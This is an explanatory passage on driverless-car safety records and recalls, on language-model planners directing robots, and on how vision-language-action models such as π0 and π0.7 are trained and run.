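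The national death rate is an imperfect benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo mostly hasn't driven. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's clean record through 2024 was weak evidence about deaths.

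Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate than large ones. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles of driving. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a reduction in injuries can be shown far sooner. Driverless cars had 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

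Human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, according to the IIHS. By the same formula, a company with a smaller fleet could show that it beats average drivers with just 2 million driverless miles and no injury crash. Tesla claims zero injuries in its driverless taxis, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). However, the IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can turn their crash counts into rates. Researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, but a company with a reassuring mix could have far too many crashes.

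The newsletter Understanding Robots described nearly flawless rides with Waymo, Tesla and Zoox in San Francisco, but noted that even 100 perfect rides reveal little about safety, because people drive tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. Miles driven with a safety driver don't settle the question either, because the driver may prevent crashes the car would have had on its own.

### School buses, floodwater and closed lanes

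Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in particular situations. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can understate such failures, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The best documented examples are Waymo's recalls from December 2025 onwards, each of which involved a different ability that the car lacked.

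Waymo's cars sometimes chose wrongly between two rules about school buses. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars were also designed to get out of the way of buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. In one case in Austin, a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

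Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the following month. The Austin school district recorded at least five more violations after the update. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and most of the violations it is examining came after the update.

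On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. It slowed down but kept going, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes, and the flood washed it off the road. The software lacked a reliable rule for when uncertainty about depth should make the car stop. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

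In April 2026, six driverless cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A planner may drive between cones if it treats each one as a separate object to avoid, rather than recognising, as a person would, that the row closes the whole lane.

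Waymo updated its software in June and returned to freeways, but its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

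California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway service in all its markets. On 19 November it filed a recall that Rivers reports covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. Waymo still had no final fix at the end of the month. Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the department that they detect and respond correctly to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

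A second recall on the same day concerned how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. One Waymo followed an officer's directions, then lost sight of the officer and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the officer had signalled the car to stop and that passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember the instruction. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

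Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus failures or the closed-lane incidents, so they don't add to its crash rate. But workers in a closed lane depend on every car staying out of it. The published crash comparisons also cover only surface streets, so they don't show how safe the cars are on freeways. One faulty software release can affect thousands of cars within weeks, as happened with the school buses. Fixes can spread just as fast, but two of these problems returned after Waymo had announced a fix.

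### What remote assistants do

Driverless cars still get help from people. A remote operator steers or brakes the car, while a remote assistant gives it information as it drives itself. Waymo uses remote assistance. When a car can't interpret a scene, it can send its camera views to a person, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software still controls the steering and brakes, so a slow mobile connection doesn't delay an emergency stop.

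Remote assistance works best when a car has stopped and can't determine what to do, and less well when it makes a mistake without detecting a problem. For example, a car that hasn't recognised a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request for help. As part of the June recall, Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that enter such zones. Assistance doesn't always resolve problems quickly. Domonoske watched a Waymo block an intersection in Los Angeles for about four minutes while a construction worker shouted and waved at it.

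Federal crash reports don't currently separate remote operation from remote assistance, and the IIHS researchers want them to. A driverless crash rate also doesn't include how often people had to help, so it measures the safety of the whole service, including its staff, not just the software.

### Who runs driverless cars, and where

Waymo has by far the largest driverless service in the United States. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae. More than 1,000 of its cars are in Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). Before the November pause, it offered freeway trips in only five of its markets.

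Tesla's service covers a large territory in the San Francisco Bay Area, but every car there has a safety driver. In January 2026, Tesla began running a few cars in Austin with no one inside to supervise. It has since expanded driverless service to other Texas cities and to Florida. Texas Public Radio counted more than 1,500 Tesla vehicles registered for autonomous service in Texas in November, up from 42 in May.

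Understanding Robots counted 578 registered Teslas in October, including 158 Cybercabs. Registration doesn't show how many of these cars carry passengers, or how many do so without a supervisor. The Cybercab count gives a firmer minimum for cars without a supervisor, because the two-seater has no steering wheel or pedals and so can't have a safety driver. Asianet Newsable reports that Tesla has since opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas and invited some customers near Austin to buy one for $29,990 plus $299 a month. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

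Zoox, which Amazon owns, has about 100 vehicles without steering wheels or pedals. In Las Vegas, they run without drivers between fixed destinations such as hotels and the airport. In San Francisco, Zoox was still giving free rides in October, some to invited users and others from a single storefront to about a dozen chosen places. A driving record from such routes wouldn't show how well the cars handle a whole city.

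In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The American crash reports don't cover their Chinese fleets, and ride counts alone aren't enough to tell whether they are safer than Waymo. A comparison would require mileage and crash records collected to a common standard, which even the American companies don't yet have.

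## Language models that plan while another system moves the robot

In Waymo's cars, a vision-language model gives hints while faster networks control the motion. Many robots that handle objects divide the work more sharply. A language model chooses the steps of a task, and a separate controller carries out each one. The model contributes general knowledge, such as the fact that a sponge can clean up a spill. It can take seconds to decide because the controller handles anything that must happen quickly.

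### SayCan

Google researchers built a robot on this principle in early 2022. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes their system, SayCan, for a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. Its language model, PaLM, was trained on text that included a great deal about kitchens, but it received no images of this one. Without restrictions, such a model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink even if the room doesn't have one. SayCan therefore restricts the model to rating skills from a fixed list. Each skill has a short name, such as "pick up the sponge", and a trained policy that can attempt it.

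For every skill on the list, SayCan multiplies two probabilities:

score(skill) = p(name of skill | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current state, skill).

Each skill's score is the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's name as the next step of the plan. The second comes from a value function, a network that estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete the skill from where it is now. This network is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is a probability of success. The product is the probability that the skill brings progress, if a failed skill brings none and a successful one brings progress with the probability the language model assigned. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds its name to the text and scores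 the list again, until "done" scores highest.

Suppose a person says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

If the robot followed the language model's scores alone, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying each step's score by its chance of success ranks finding a sponge above picking one up. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85. If the language model now gives that step 0.60, the product is 0.51, the highest of any step, so the robot tries to pick up the sponge.

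Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions and asked three people to judge each result. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, it chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In the real kitchen, planning fell only to 81%, but execution fell to 60%. The gap was wider in an experiment with drawers, where the robot planned all 21 requests correctly but completed a third of them, because the policy for handling drawers kept failing.

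Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen dropped from 84% to 67%. The drop was steepest, from 64% to 18%, on instructions that depended on what the robot had already done or was holding. The estimates roughly halved the planning error rate, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that the estimates nearly double performance. A better language model also helped. With FLAN, a smaller model, the same robot planned correctly 70% of the time and completed 61% of its tasks.

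On the 15 longest tasks, the robot planned correctly 73% of the time and finished the task 47% of the time. The language model caused most of the failures, often by ending the task too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

### Telling the planner what happened

SayCan adds a skill's name to its text once the robot has run the skill, whether or not it worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the text still lists "pick up the sponge" as a past step. The value function's scores may reflect the problem, but the language model has no record of it. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Inner Monologue*, a follow-up by Huang and colleagues, gives the language model feedback from success detectors, from programs that describe the scene, or from a person. If a detector showed that the gripper was empty, the model could select the same skill again or one that finds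 another sponge. This is closed-loop control at the level of whole steps, which take seconds or minutes, rather than motor commands.

### A slow planner and a fast mover

Roboticists often call the planner System 2 and the part that produces movements System 1, after the psychological distinction between deliberate and automatic thinking. System 1 is now commonly a VLA. A humanoid may also have a System 0, which coordinates the joints and keeps the robot upright.

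These parts run at very different speeds. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, pauses for seconds at a time when it controls a robot, according to Understanding Robots. The largest version of RT-2, Google's 2023 VLA, produced one to three commands a second. π0, a later, smaller VLA from Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to produce a one-second action chunk. *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated test in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, includes a System 0. NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7 sends walking, height and torso commands to a whole-body controller, which updates the legs and waist 50 times a second.

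Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, also has two parts. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans the task, can search the web for information such as local recycling rules, and sends each step in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which moves the robot. The VLA can also write out brief reasoning before it acts, so it does some of the planning too.

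Planning and movement are split between systems partly because of differences in model size. Understanding Robots puts the largest vision-language-action models (VLAs) in wide use at about 15 billion parameters, compared with an estimate of trillions for Astra. The VLAs are fast and produce plausible movements, but they are weaker at planning far ahead and coping with new settings.

A language model that plans well can't make up for missing skills in the system that moves the robot. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Action Agent* that several systems now have a language model direct a VLA, and that each call to the VLA is still limited by what the VLA has learned. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) measured how much this matters by pairing Astra with the VLA π0.5 on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated manipulation tasks.

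| Arrangement | Success | Astra tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra checks every movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Astra checks four proposed movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra checks movements, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

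Setting subgoals did not improve performance. Astra and the system that moves the robot did well together only when Astra could accept, change or reject each movement before the robot made it, which meant Astra was doing part of the other system's job. Checking four movements at a time required fewer checks than checking each one separately and worked at least as well. However, the simulation paused while Astra thought, and in the real world a tipping cup would keep falling during that time.

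### HomeBody

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Stanford and Caltech, leaves out the VLA and connects Astra directly to five skills on a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The skills are navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking from an open drawer. Astra chooses which skill to use and on what, and the skill generates the motion. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines its hand up with the handle, hooks it and walks backward.

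The robot first explores the kitchen. Astra chooses where it goes, while cameras and a lidar record the room. Astra then uses the recordings to build a digital twin, a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in simulation software. Together with stored images, the copy serves as the robot's memory of things it can no longer see. In one task, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out a bad carton. The medicine was out of view, so Astra used the stored images to find the right drawer. The robot opened it with its right hand, handed over the medicine and disposed of the carton with its left. In the other task, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice.

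When a grasp fails, the skill first retries on its own, with a different grip or from a new position. If that doesn't help, it reports the failure to Astra, feedback that SayCan lacked, and Astra changes the plan.

Huh and colleagues stress that HomeBody needed no training data from the kitchen. That is an advantage over a policy that has to learn each new home, but the robot had mapped the room in detail before it started work. It can also use only the skills in its library, so wiping the counter would require a new one. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* lists further limits that the researchers acknowledge. The robot stands still between actions while Astra plans, the robot's finger motors overheat in longer use, and the digital twin takes time and money to build. Parts of the video run at 14 times real speed. Two tasks in one laboratory kitchen show that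 the design can work, but they are too few to give a success rate.

### Why long tasks fail, and what a retry is worth

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time therefore completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

If the robot notices every failure and tries again once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰ = 0.95. To do as well without retries, the robot would need a success rate of 99.7% on each step.

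The calculation assumes that the robot detects every failure, that it can undo the damage, and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Let q be the share of failures that the robot both notices and can undo, and r the chance that the retry works. The chance of getting through one step is then

s = p + (1 − p)qr.

If each step of a 20-step task has a 95% chance of working the first time, and a single retry has the same chance, a robot that notices and can undo every failure completes 95% of tasks. If it notices and can undo only half of its failures, it completes 59%. If it notices and can undo all of them, but a retry works only half the time because the cause of the failure is still there, it completes 60%. With both problems, it completes 47%.

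All three assumptions failed in trials that the joint research team ran with Astra in simulation. Astra sometimes failed without noticing. It treated a mug as hung because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. Some failures could not be undone, as when a cup spilled its liquid or, in another task, a peg fell to the floor out of reach. Repeating the same movement rarely helped, and recovery usually required a different strategy. Astra managed to fold a pair of glasses after it switched to approaching from the side and tested its grip with a small lift.

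The formula also omits the risk that a later step will undo an earlier one. In one trial, Astra hung a pair of headphones on a stand, then pulled them off while adjusting an earcup. The attempt ran out of steps before Astra could hang them up again.

Retries still help a lot when recovery is possible. With ten times as many steps on RoboDojo, Astra's success rate after studying demonstrations roughly tripled, to 81.9%. The extra steps helped much less on LHPR-VLN, which tests whether an agent can reach several destinations in turn, because Astra lost track of its plan and wandered.

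Real robots can't retry so freely. Hard contact set off protective stops that usually ended the trial, and an overheated torso ended both attempts to have one robot collect flowers. On a G1, Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single manipulation trial took more than an hour.

### Measurements of planning and spatial reasoning

In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test, language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner to deliver butter. The robot had to drive to an office kitchen, wait for someone to load the butter, confirm the pickup, deliver the butter and return to its dock. It had no gripper, so failures came mostly from planning and navigation rather than from handling objects. Futurism's *Robot Meltdown* reports an average completion rate of 40%, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performing best.

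By late 2026, handling objects had become a bigger obstacle than moving around a simulated building. The testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to direct a simulated G1 humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in the rack across 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which is less than three months older. In a separate experiment, seven of the models broke a dish at least once despite having information that it was fragile.

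The RoboDojo results for the original Astra follow a similar pattern. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with tasks that required precision. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. Astra briefly led the ranking because enough of the tasks depended on knowledge, and a couple more precision tasks could have put another model first.

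Zhang and colleagues find that general models are good at judging spatial relations in words but struggle to specify a gripper's exact position and orientation. Their system gives the model two close-up views at right angles and a translucent preview of the arm's next pose. If a held bowl is slightly off target, the model drags it to the right place in the image, and the software converts the drag into a movement. The system succeeded in 75.6% of trials on LIBERO-Pro, another simulated benchmark. On real robots, success also depends on what the model can see. When the joint research team asked Astra to put a flower in a vase, a one-armed robot failed because its wrist camera couldn't see the vase's mouth. With two arms, Astra succeeded after moving the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening.

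Long tasks remain much harder than short ones. In the same team's real-world trials, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in only 9 of 23 attempts to navigate and search with a mobile robot. The robots and tasks differed, so small failures compounding over more steps explain at most part of the gap. The company Figure reports that its Helix 2.5 system completed 56% of whole household tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 unfamiliar homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody outside the company has reviewed this result. If such a task had 20 independent steps, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 97% of the time to complete 56% of tasks.

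Results like these depend on both planning and movement. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated household benchmark, isolates planning by giving all its robots the same set of skills and leaving out motor control. A good score would show that a model can plan household tasks, but not that a robot could physically carry them out.

### Whether the division will last

Epoch AI, a research institute, expects off-the-shelf models to take on more of the deciding and tracking in robot tasks. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose, and Elon Musk has said that Grok, his company xAI's model, will coordinate Tesla's Optimus robots. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that once robots can reliably perform single dexterous acts, the intelligence to chain them together will already be available. SayCan's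 drawers and the unloaded washing machines support his view that dexterity is the main difficulty. But Astra wrongly counted the mug as hung because of a failure of checking, and more skilful hands would not have helped the planner detect that the step still needed doing.

Researchers disagree about whether robots will continue to need a separate system to control movement. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might eventually both reason and act well. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would probably still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

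## Models trained to turn images and instructions into movement

SayCan's language model chose among ready-made skills, and separate policies moved the arm. A vision-language-action model (VLA) generates the movement itself. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) therefore does not count systems like SayCan as VLAs. Developers want a VLA to keep the general knowledge of the vision-language model it started from while it learns to move, but this has proved difficult.

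### What goes in and what comes out

π0.7, which the American start-up Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, is a typical recent VLA. It takes in up to four camera views, one from the front, one from each wrist and, on mobile robots, one from the rear. It also receives the current angles of the robot's joints and an instruction. The vision-language model at its core, which researchers call the backbone, cuts each image into patches, converts patches and words into lists of numbers, and relates them to one another.

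The model outputs an action chunk of 50 steps. Each step contains a target for every joint and gripper, and a simple feedback controller moves the motors towards those targets. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second. According to Ai, Amin and colleagues in *π0.7*, the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

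### Movements written as tokens

RT-2, from 2023, generated movements one token at a time, much as Waymo's research models generate a car's path. *Large Language Models for Robotics* (2023) describes how RT-2's developers represented robot actions as text tokens and mixed them into the training data. The existing network then needed no new parts to output movements.

The simplest way to turn a movement into tokens is to divide each joint's range into bins and give each bin its own token. This reduces precision. If a joint turns through 180 degrees and has 256 bins, each bin is 0.7 degrees wide, so a gripper half a metre from the joint moves in jumps of about 6 millimetres. The method also produces a lot of tokens. Two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, need 14 numbers per step, or 700 tokens for a 50-step chunk, and the model has to generate them one after another.

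FAST, a later method from Physical Intelligence, shortens the sequence. It describes each joint's path through the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds the result, and merges frequent combinations into single tokens. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues report in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that π0-FAST, which uses this method, still needs about 750 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card to produce one second of movement.

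### Movements refined from noise

Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) instead uses flow matching, which refines random numbers into a whole chunk of actions in a few steps. Alpamayo-R1 generates a car's path in much the same way. In π0, a smaller network attached to the backbone, called the action expert, does the refining.

To train it, developers take a recorded chunk a and a chunk of random noise ε, and mix them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1. In the notation of Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, the mixture is

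a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa.

The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the context C, which includes the images, the instruction and the state of the robot. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, a − ε. In its basic form, the training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E‖v(a_τ, τ, C) − (a − ε)‖².

If one number in the chunk has a recorded value of 0.8 and its noise is −0.4, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is −0.1 and the correct answer is 1.2. A prediction of 1.0 adds 0.04 to the loss.

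When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to aim for, so the software starts with random noise. The network computes a direction (a velocity), the software shifts the noise a short way in that direction, and the process repeats. Fan and colleagues use ten of these denoising steps and π0.7 uses five.

A network that predicted the movement directly, with a squared-error loss, would average the demonstrations, which is as risky as averaging a car's possible paths around an obstacle. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), so that the average is 0. With flow matching, the best possible prediction for a current value x is

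v(x, τ) = (tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²) − x)/(1 − τ),

if the noise follows a standard normal distribution. Starting from a random value of 0.3, five steps of length 0.2 give:

| τ | Value before the step | Predicted velocity | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.300 | −0.300 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.240 | −0.206 | 0.199 |
| 0.4 | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.205 |
| 0.6 | 0.205 | 1.103 | 0.425 |
| 0.8 | 0.425 | 2.873 | 1.000 |

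At first, the value could belong to either movement, so the prediction points towards the middle. Later, the right-hand route becomes far more likely, and the value moves quickly to +1. If the value had started at −0.3, it would have ended at −1. Sampling tokens can also pick one route, but flow matching does so without dividing values into bins and handles all 700 numbers at once.

### Why larger models are slower

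Producing a chunk takes roughly the time to process the images and instruction, plus the number of further passes through a network multiplied by the time per pass. Larger networks take longer per pass, and writing tokens requires many passes.

RT-2 produces one to three commands a second, while π0 produces a chunk of actions in 73 milliseconds. The models differ in both size and how they generate actions. RT-2's largest version had 55 billion parameters and wrote its actions as tokens. π0 has about 3 billion parameters, and its backbone processes the scene once for each chunk, so only the small action expert has to run repeatedly.

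This comparison mixes the effect of model size with that of the output method. Driess and colleagues make a cleaner comparison between π0 and π0-FAST, two models from the same family. π0 can issue new chunks of movement about 10 times a second, while π0-FAST, which writes movements as tokens, can do so only 1.3 times a second.

π0.7 is larger, with 4 billion parameters in the backbone and 860 million in the action expert. On an H100 processor, it takes 38 milliseconds in its leanest form and up to 127 with all its optional inputs. The robot keeps moving during that time, so Ai and colleagues simulate delays of up to 12 control steps in training, and the model learns to continue smoothly from movements already under way. A separate model with 14 billion parameters, which generates pictures of what the scene should look like next, takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s. It has to run in the background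 while the robot works from the most recent picture.

### What images and text from the web contribute

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Building Vision-Language-Action Models for Generalist Robots*, tested how much a VLA gains from its pretrained backbone. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, covers more than 600 experiments with eight vision-language models and four ways of attaching actions to them.

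Li and colleagues ran several simulated tests, including CALVIN, which has four versions of a tabletop scene. They trained models on three versions and tested them on the fourth, asking for up to five tasks in a row. They report that their best model improved on earlier policies by 12.6 percentage points for a single task and 30.3 points for all five. To test whether pretraining was responsible, they also trained some of the same networks without it. The pretrained versions performed better in new scenes and needed less robot data.

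The other ablations, in which researchers change one part of a system at a time, support several choices that developers have since made:

- Continuous actions consistently worked better than tokens.
- Models that took in earlier images as well as the current one did better, because a single image can hide an object or leave out what the robot has just done. The best design processed each moment in the backbone's usual format and combined the moments in a separate part that produced the actions.
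- Larger backbones needed less robot data to reach the same performance.
- Pretraining on data from other robots didn't consistently help, though further training on the target robot could then bring a clear gain.

Two backbones, KosMos and PaliGemma, did much better than the other six. Li and colleagues conclude that thorough vision-language pretraining is essential. The comparison with unpretrained networks supports this better than the ranking does, since the eight backbones also differ in size and design. Their real-robot test used 20 tasks, with three attempts per task in each of five settings, including unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Their model did better than the earlier VLAs in every setting.

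### How robot training can damage that knowledge

Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence found that the company's π0 model had partly stopped responding to language. When told to put a spoon in a bin, it grasped a piece of trash instead. They attribute this to the action expert, which starts with random weights. Early in training, the corrections passed back from the action expert to the backbone are mostly noise, and they can overwrite connections that the backbone needs to interpret instructions.

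The obvious remedy is to freeze the backbone and train only the new parts. In Driess and colleagues' tests, this reduced success to 0%, because a model trained on web images had never needed to represent the details that a robot needs. They combined three other measures and called the result knowledge insulation. They block the corrections from the action expert to the backbone. They train the backbone to predict the same movements as tokens, so that it still learns about robots. They also keep ordinary image-and-text examples in the training data. The combined loss is

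L = token-prediction loss + α × flow-matching loss,

where α sets the balance between the two. The finished robot generates its movements with the action expert alone, so it doesn't pay for the tokens in speed. The backbone learns faster this way too. π0.7 uses this recipe.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a recording may contain hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction. If a scene nearly always leads to the same task, the model can predict the movement from the images without using the instruction.

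LIBERO-PRO changes familiar tasks so that replaying a learned movement fails. Some tests swap the positions of objects, and others name a different object in the same scene. π0 succeeded in 0% of trials, while π0.5, which has knowledge insulation, averaged 11%. Nearly all of π0.5's successes came when objects had moved. When the instruction named a different object, it succeeded at most 1% of the time.

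Xu and colleagues therefore train the action expert in two stages. They treat the policy as a product of two terms:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π(a | v) × p(ℓ | v, a).

The first term is how plausible movement a is in scene v, and the second is how well instruction ℓ fits that movement. In the first stage, the action expert learns plausible movements from images alone, with the backbone frozen. The second stage adds the instruction. By then, the corrections passed from the expert to the backbone are no longer random, so the two can safely learn together. This raised the average on LIBERO-PRO to 27%. In a separate pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, the model reached 84%, compared with 70% for π0.5.

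A 27% success rate is still poor. The general-purpose model in Zhang and colleagues' system reached 75.6%, although the two teams may not have used the same tasks. Robot training may leave a backbone less able to apply an instruction than a general-purpose model without it.

### π0.7 and its detailed prompts

Earlier Physical Intelligence models received a short description of the task, such as "clean up the kitchen". This caused a problem when the company added more varied data. If one person folds a shirt quickly and another folds it clumsily, a model that receives the same instruction for both learns something in between. Developers usually discard the poorer recordings to avoid this.

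π0.7's developers kept them and labelled them. Its training data include failed attempts, runs by earlier models and videos of people, each with a prompt that describes how the task went.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The basic instruction |
| Current step | Pick up the peeler | Absent from 30% of examples that have goal images |
| Goal images | The scene at the end of the step | Present in 25% of examples |
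| Speed | 8,000 control steps | All three ratings absent from 15% of examples, and each one from a further 5% |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | As for speed |
| Mistake | False | As for speed |
| Type of command | Joint angles | Always present |

The model is deliberately trained on incomplete prompts, so an operator can later leave parts out. In normal use, the software sets the prompt to quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the range in the recordings.

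It can also exaggerate the effect of those ratings. At each denoising step, the software computes one direction with the ratings in the prompt and another without them, and uses

direction with + β × (direction with − direction without).

Ai and colleagues set β between 1.3 and 2.2. For example, if the two directions were 1.0 and 0.8, with β at 1.7, the robot would use 1.34, a stronger push towards whatever distinguishes good recordings from average ones.

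To test the labels, the company sorted its laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of them, and on the full set. Performance kept improving as poorer recordings were added with labels, but could get worse when the labels were left out. The single π0.7 model also matched versions of an earlier model, π*0.6, that had been specialised through reinforcement learning for laundry, coffee making or building boxes.

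π0.7 follows instructions better than its predecessors as well. In one test, the robot had to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of every recording of that task. π0.5 and π0.6 struggled, while π0.7 mostly managed it. When Ai and colleagues asked for food to go from the microwave back to the fridge, π0.7 needed the generated goal images to succeed. The images came from a model trained on a great deal of web data, so part of the resistance to habit came from outside the VLA.

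### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry-folding data on a pair of small, light arms. It then used its π0.7 model to fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and awkward for people to control remotely. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms but no laundry.

People operating the small arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the way the UR5e arms are mounted. So it did more than replay the recorded motion on a different robot.

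For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote control. They knew how to fold shirts with the small arms but had never tried it with the UR5e and got no practice. Each made three attempts. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average. With goal images, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and completed 85.6% of the task on average.

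This shows that a VLA can transfer a delicate skill to a robot on which it was never trained to perform it. It is weaker evidence that the model equals human experts, because a result near 80% in 30 attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and the operators would presumably have improved with practice. The 80.6% can't be a simple share of 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83%, so the company must have counted or averaged in some other way.

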